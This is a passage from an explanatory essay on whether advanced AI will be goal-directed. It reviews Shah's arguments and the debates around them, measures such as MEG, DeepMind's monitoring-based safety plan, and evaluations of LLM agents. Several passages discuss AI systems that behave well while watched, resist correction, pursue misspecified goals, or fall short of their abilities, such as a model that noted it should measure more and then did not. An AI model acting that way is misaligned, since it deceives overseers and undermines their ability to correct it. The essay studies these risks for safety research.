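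Shimi replied that it looks extremely hard to prove that no such definition exists. He had also tried working backward from the risk arguments, without success. When he went through Omohundro's reasons for expecting an AI to improve itself and become more rational, each one relied on the idea that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goals, which was the idea he was trying to define. He therefore preferred to formalize the cluster of intuitions first and then check whether the risk arguments hold, and he guessed that they would. Kokotajlo still worried that testing definitions against intuition could rule out some that work well for the risk argument, and Shimi agreed that such a definition would be acceptable.

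Ngo disagreed for a different reason. The review had criticized his six traits for describing how goal-directedness emerges instead of what it implies about behavior. He answered that a definition should help people use a system's training to predict its behavior before they can observe it, because nobody had an artificial general intelligence to study and a deceptive system might behave well while people were watching. If a dangerous goal appeared, developers would also need to know why in order to change the training. Shimi wanted a definition that researchers could check in an existing system before they asked how training produces the property. Ngo thought researchers had to do both together. He compared agency to tables and democracy, which people understand well enough without a formal definition.

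Kokotajlo and Shah are right that a definition can fit ordinary usage perfectly and still tell us nothing about AI risk. But a definition chosen to make the argument valid may describe systems that nobody will ever build. Shah addressed this in a post of January 2023, where he asked for a notion of "objective" that meets two conditions:

- Probable: there is good reason to expect that powerful future AI systems will have objectives in this sense.
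- Predictive: knowing a system's objective makes it possible to predict what the system will do in novel situations. By this he meant situations as unfamiliar as those in which an AI would deliberately carry out a catastrophic plan.

Shah could not find a notion of a system's objective that both applied to the systems training is likely to produce and supported confident predictions about their behavior. If the objective is the reward function that developers used in training, systems trained by reinforcement learning certainly have one, but in new situations they usually break, and sometimes they competently pursue something else. If the objective is instead the measure that a circuit in the neural network uses to rate outcomes and control every decision, it would support confident predictions, but Shah saw no strong argument that training will produce such a circuit. A looser definition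 that requires only "something like optimization" would cover more systems but support far fewer conclusions about what they will do.

Definitions based on behavior have the same problem. Many goals can fit everything a system did in training but lead to different predictions about what it will do next. A simple goal that fits the system in every possible situation would be Predictive, but Shah doubted that it was Probable. If complicated goals are allowed, every system has a goal that fits its behavior, but knowing that goal yields no new predictions.

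Shah concluded that the arguments for AI risk are plausible enough to justify work on alignment, but not strong enough to show that catastrophe will follow without it. He suggested that researchers drop the word "objective" and state their predictions directly, by saying what an AI tended to do in training, what it will do in some new situation, and why. One commenter objected that the same reasoning would rule out talking about human goals. Shah replied that people have long experience of other humans and can look into their own minds, but have neither advantage with advanced AI. But people can gain experience with AI, so it is worth asking how to measure goal-directedness in existing systems.

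### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure based on the intentional stance, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right.

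1. Choose the decision to explain and a possible goal. Here the decision is which way to move, and the goal gives a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behavior that achieves it. This covers every level of skill without assuming anything else about the mouse. In this case the probability of moving toward the cheese is e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>), where β is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and rises toward infinity as the mouse approaches perfection.
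3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.
4. Compare the result with random guessing. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. For a coin flip, it is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because knowing the goal makes its moves just as predictable. The paper notes that a minus sign could mark such cases.

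Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score, nor should it, since only the relative sizes of utilities matter. A system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. If the goal is unknown, the method can search a class of utility functions and report the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. Scores fell as they made the agent act at random more often. They also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal area, because more policies then did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The search over unknown goals still gave high scores with the larger goal area, because the best route led to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained that route better than the stated one.

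The score depends heavily on what the researchers choose to measure. If a utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which repeats Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. They avoid the problem by using goals about the environment, but a system's score can be misleadingly low if it is pursuing a goal the researchers didn't think to include. The calculation also requires being able to run different policies in the environment, and it may be impractical in large environments.

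MEG describes behavior only in the situations where researchers measured it, which is a more serious limit for the risk argument. In ordinary TicTacToe, Shah's lookup table and minimax program would get the same score, although only the minimax program can adapt to new rules.

### Does it matter who chooses the goals?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind is objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

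Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are weaker objections to MEG than they seem. One has a grid with no cheese, another has a stone in place of the mouse, and a third has a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In each case, random behavior does as well as the best possible behavior, so MEG gives a score of 0 if the goal concerns only the final outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest available score, so every behavior is equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a stone's failure to move is no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

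The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or just something yellow. Adding a second mouse causes another problem, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Methods that handle such mutual reasoning quickly come to require too much computation.

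Looking inside the system does not easily settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that a network does not encode its goal directly, since very different weights can perform the same task. However, the experiment provides little evidence about agents, because sorting points into two groups is not a goal in Shah's sense and the classifier saw only the raw weights, not the network's activity.

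A score can depend on a chosen set of goals and still help with prediction. Suppose that all the cheese a mouse has ever seen was yellow, and that it always ran to the cheese. "It wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" both score 0.69. Then a researcher puts white cheese on one side and a yellow block on the other. The two hypotheses now predict opposite moves, and the mouse's choices will favor one of them, regardless of which the researcher preferred. The original score could not be used to predict the result of this test, because it was the same for both hypotheses.

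Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They would rather observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with several agents, without first deciding what the goals are. They acknowledge the objection that the simulations may go out of date as people find new uses for AI.

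According to earlier work cited in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal by changing its environment and watching what happens. This works only if the agent pursues its goal perfectly, even in new environments, and the observer can see everything and freely design the tests. Agents built from language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

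Some tests measure only how firmly a system keeps a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that includes attempts to divert a system from its goal. At the lowest level, the system only reacts to its immediate situation. At the next level, it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and at the level after that, it keeps the goal within a single context or for a short time. Such persistence is relevant to the last step of the Misspecified Goal argument. But a system could ignore a stranger's attempts to divert it and still accept a correction from the people responsible for it, so a test for that argument would have to include both kinds of intervention.

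## Will people build goal-directed AI, and have they already?

Even if intelligence does not require goals, people may have practical reasons to build AI systems that pursue them. Shah weighs five such reasons in his third post, from early January 2019. He separates them from the coherence arguments because, if goal-directed systems are just the most convenient kind to build, researchers could look for other designs that do the same tasks, or persuade each other not to build the dangerous kind.

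### Five reasons to expect goals

The simplest reason to expect people to build goal-directed AI is that they have goals and want help achieving them. Shah answers that this only requires the person and the AI together to work toward the person's goal. He imagines someone who decides each day what an AI should do, and an AI that plans only for that day. Such a system could be extremely powerful without any long-term goal, though he thinks powerful optimization over even a single day is probably unsafe. He concedes that if the AI is much more intelligent than its user, the user will do best to delegate most decisions, and the AI may then look mostly goal-directed by itself.

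Goal-directed AI can also find solutions that people would not have thought of. Shah's example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised expert players in 2016. He considers this a good argument, because few other known methods let AI exceed human performance. He would still look for alternatives, such as a system that reasons as people do but for much longer, or one that asks for clarification when its instructions could mean very different things. In the comments, he added that AlphaGo's successor is goal-directed because it searches through possible continuations. He would not call its neural network goal-directed without that search, even though the network would still beat most people at Go.

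Reinforcement learning seems to aim directly at goals, since its mathematical objective is to find the actions that will earn the most reward over all future time. Shah guessed in 2019 that it was the most likely route to AI that exceeds human performance. But he observed that the agents of the time mostly repeated behavior that had worked before and rarely coped with situations unlike their training. They also learned in episodes (separate runs with a definite end, such as single games), so he expected them not to aim for anything beyond the end of an episode. To train an AI chief executive this way, developers would have to let it run many companies from start to finish and learn from the results, which would take far too long. Shah thought they would need some other method, which might not produce a goal-directed system.

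One commenter doubted that training in episodes limits a system's goals to the current episode. A system that learns to value something because it brings reward, the commenter argued, may also value it in future episodes. Shah replied that training would select against a system that spent an episode making money for later, because it would earn no reward in the meantime. This reply works only for long-term goals that reduce the system's reward during training.

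Another argument is that the intelligent agents we know of, humans and perhaps some animals, have goals. Shah calls this a sample of one, or slightly more if octopuses count, since their nervous systems evolved very differently from ours. Evolution, which he describes as a fairly stupid blind search, also produced all of these agents. The argument made him warier of building AI by evolutionary search, but not much more confident that every good AI system must have goals.

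Finally, goals make behavior predictable. An amateur who plays the chess champion Magnus Carlsen cannot predict his moves but can predict that he will win. Shah did not see why this was a reason to build a goal-directed system. If such systems tend to cause catastrophe, being able to predict it is little comfort. And as with the pocket calculator, he expected that knowing how a system works would give better predictions than knowing its goals.

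Shah concluded that people would probably build goal-directed AI by default, because they can easily express what they want as goals and because reinforcement learning is meant to produce agents that pursue goals. But he did not think this outcome was inevitable.

### Three alternatives

In his next post, Shah suggests three other models for future AI:

- Instructions with common sense: a person tells the system what to do in ordinary language, and the system interprets the request sensibly. It does not stop the person from giving it a new task, even though the new task will interrupt the old one, because it understands that the person would not want that. Shah thinks such a system could learn social norms, which are probably much easier to infer than human values.
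- Corrigible AI: the system accepts correction from the people responsible for it. Shah takes this idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
- Many bounded services: separate systems cooperate on hard problems, each with a limited job. One might spend an hour making a plan, while another spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for whatever follows.

Shah did not claim to know how to build any of these. He also pointed out that each has a version that optimizes for a single goal. For example, the services might maximize their total reward over all time instead of their reward for the current hour. He did not want those versions, because a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous again. He wanted the safe behavior to be part of how the system reasons, so that there would be no utility function to get wrong.

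As with the approval-directed agent, the boundary is hard to draw. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, saw little fundamental difference between an AI that wants its user to achieve her goals and one that wants a racecar to go fast, except that the first appears to lack the dangerous subgoals. Shah basically agreed. In his view, systems that maximize a known utility function are clearly goal-directed, those that maximize no simple function are not, and those that learn an uncertain goal from people fall in between.

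### What the alternatives would have to replace

Wei Dai was about equally pessimistic about AI with and without goals, because goals have advantages that the alternatives would need to reproduce. One is efficiency. If goal-directed systems do more with less human involvement, competition may push developers back toward them. Another commenter gave military examples. Autonomous drones can operate where an enemy jams communications, and the operators of some missile defense systems already have only seconds to override the computer. Shah replied that the risk of causing a catastrophe makes a system less efficient, and he hoped to convince the relevant developers of the danger. But he acknowledged that they might underestimate it or race each other anyway, and he gave this objection significant weight.

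Wei Dai also thought researchers had a head start on the theory of goal-directed agents, whereas nobody knew whether a comparable theory of corrigibility was possible. Shah was less worried, because he thought an informal solution would very likely be good enough and doubted there was time for a formal one. Wei Dai answered that theory also helps people think clearly, and that corrigible agents were very confusing. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest downside of trying to build AI without goals.

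A third advantage of goal-directed AI is that it could be less vulnerable to human error. The alternatives depend on people to supervise them, and people can be manipulated or fail to cooperate. Shah pointed out that a goal would have to come from people too. Wei Dai suggested that the goal could be based on what people would want under much better conditions for thinking. Real supervisors might be corrupted before they could find out what that is. Shah conceded that a goal-directed AI could solve this problem and that it was unclear whether the alternatives could.

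Wei Dai most directly challenged Shah's example of an agent without goals, a system that imitates a person. Dai argued that to predict what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation, the imitator seems to need to work out what would achieve the person's goal, which is the same computation the person would do. Shah replied that people are only partly goal-directed, and that the imitator still takes its direction from the person. If it found a resource the person had never seen, an imitator aware of its own uncertainty could check what the person would do before taking it. He admitted that the imitation methods of the time would extrapolate instead, and might take the resource, ignore it or burn it.

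Another commenter noticed that Shah's reply holds only if the imitator keeps learning. If training ends while the person is pursuing one goal, the imitator will probably keep pursuing it after the person has changed her mind. Shah agreed. A fixed copy of a goal-directed person therefore raises much the same worry as a system with its own goal.

Kosoy doubted that people could do without goal-directed AI, because others may build dangerous AI and defending against it would require sophisticated long-term plans for changing the physical world. Kosoy regarded the ability to make such plans as goal-directed almost by definition. Shah replied that a system can plan without pursuing power or survival, and gave Google Maps as an example. It finds a route, and a person decides whether to drive it.

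Kosoy answered that Google Maps works within a model that people gave it, while a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world and discover that resources and survival are useful. Having people carry out the plan would not help much either, because if they cannot understand it, they are in effect an extension of the AI. Shah's example shows that planning and acting can be separate, but the separation protects people only if they can check the plan, and a plan to defend the world from a more intelligent adversary could be very hard to check.

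### How Shah's expectations changed

Kosoy had described Shah as wanting to solve alignment by building AI without goals. Shah answered that he might have believed this when he wrote the posts, but no longer did. At the time, he thought that simply scaling up deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He now thought it had a better chance of doing so, and wrote that "this has updated me towards powerful AI systems being goal-directed." He thought deep reinforcement learning would probably lead to strongly goal-directed systems, though he did not consider this beyond reasonable doubt.

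Shah did not expect AI systems to look like the utility maximizers of the older arguments. In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that training gives systems a collection of rules of thumb that tend to earn reward, and that they follow these rather than working out which action will earn the most. He estimated a 70 percent chance that AGI would be an inner optimizer if essentially current techniques produced it within two decades. But he expected even that system to be a mixture of rules of thumb pointing in roughly one direction, with no clean division between its goal and its intelligence.

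In a written discussion with Yudkowsky in November 2021, Shah agreed that plans with a very large impact require a system to forecast consequences, anticipate obstacles and search for ways around them, and that people would end up building systems that make such plans. He remained more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he thought this reasoning had a real chance of serving a good enough goal without much work on alignment. Their disagreement had moved from whether powerful AI would pursue goals to which goals it would pursue.

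Google DeepMind's safety plan, which Shah co-wrote, does not start from the claim that AGI will have goals. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list four background assumptions about how AGI will develop:

1. AI abilities will not stop at the human level.
2. Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.
3. AI research done by AI could accelerate progress.
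4. Abilities will not make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them.

They define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias learned in training. A system could meet this definition without a long-term goal, but the plan's first line of defense is to train a model that does not pursue misaligned goals. The second is to limit the harm if that fails, by monitoring the model and restricting its access as if it were an untrusted employee. The plan leaves goal drift, a gradual change in a system's goals, to future work.

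### What AI agents do now

As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks usually involve unfamiliar code and several failed attempts, so an agent that could only repeat what had worked before would rarely finish them. Shah's 2019 description of trained agents is therefore out of date. In an interview with AI Impacts later that year, he described how this might happen, with developers training AI on a huge variety of tasks so that it would generalize better.

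Shah's point about episodes has held up better. A day-long programming task is still a job that someone assigns and that ends, much like his example of an AI that plans for a day at a time. An observer can predict much of what the agent will do by asking what would make the software work, so the agent is goal-directed in Shah's sense. But the Misspecified Goal argument requires a system that pursues a goal over a long period and resists correction in order to achieve it. An agent that works all day to fix a bug may have no goal beyond fixing it, so its success is very little evidence that it has a long-term goal of its own.

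### Do language models try their hardest?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully a model uses its abilities on an assigned task. Shah is one of the seven authors. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor. Maximum entropy goal-directedness does not correct for ability in this way.

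In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has some random error. To find out what the model is capable of, the researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors and always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimeters on average. If the simulated builder averages 17 centimeters and the model's own towers average 16, the model scores 0.5.

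Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, on four main tasks using three to five blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained far below what its abilities allowed.

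The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general tendency. Everitt and colleagues also found that longer conversations did not explain the drop in effort. But developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The researchers measured only how well a model pursued the goal in its instructions, so the results do not show whether it had goals of its own. The exact scores are also a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable.

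### A key that opens nothing

Shah's characterization depends on what a system does in new circumstances, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes closer to testing that. In this 2026 study, researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move one step at a time through a grid with walls to reach a goal square. It chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The model was apparently responding to the positions of the goal and walls, not just recalling a few memorized layouts.

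The researchers then added a locked door, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward it. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This looks more like a habit than pursuit of the assigned goal, and someone who knew only that goal would not predict it.

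They also trained a small classifier to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and it got about 70% of squares right. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been among the best moves on the grid reconstructed by the classifier. Many of the mistakes may therefore reflect an inaccurate map rather than a failure to seek the goal, although some of the matches could be coincidence. Simple changes to the activity at single layers did not alter the model's moves, so the researchers have not shown that the model uses this map to decide where to go. They also chose the model's goal, and each run ended within a limited number of steps.

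### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If an AI system competently pursues the wrong goal, its errors should point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which comes from the model's typical answer being wrong, and variance, which comes from its answers differing between attempts. They call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". A model that always answers B when the correct answer is C has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that gives different wrong answers on different attempts has a higher error-incoherence.

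They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy as the shorter half.

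A blog post titled *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* gives a different explanation. A short chain of reasoning may support only one or two answers to a question, while a longer one can make more answers look plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions, and could appear whatever model answered them.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target sooner than they learned to approach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble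 industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so a model that almost never fails can still score close to 1 if its few errors are scattered. Consistent errors are not necessarily evidence of a goal, since someone who has learned the wrong date for a battle will repeat it every time. The measure also covers only failures, so it does not show how steadily a system pursues a goal when it succeeds.

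The experiments also don't test systems trained toward the wrong objective, the case that matters most for the Misspecified Goal argument. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives matched what people wanted on these tasks. If developers train a system toward the wrong objective, greater capability may reduce both its random errors and its departures from that objective, so that it pursues the wrong objective more consistently. Hägele and colleagues say they worry about this case and call for more research on preventing it.
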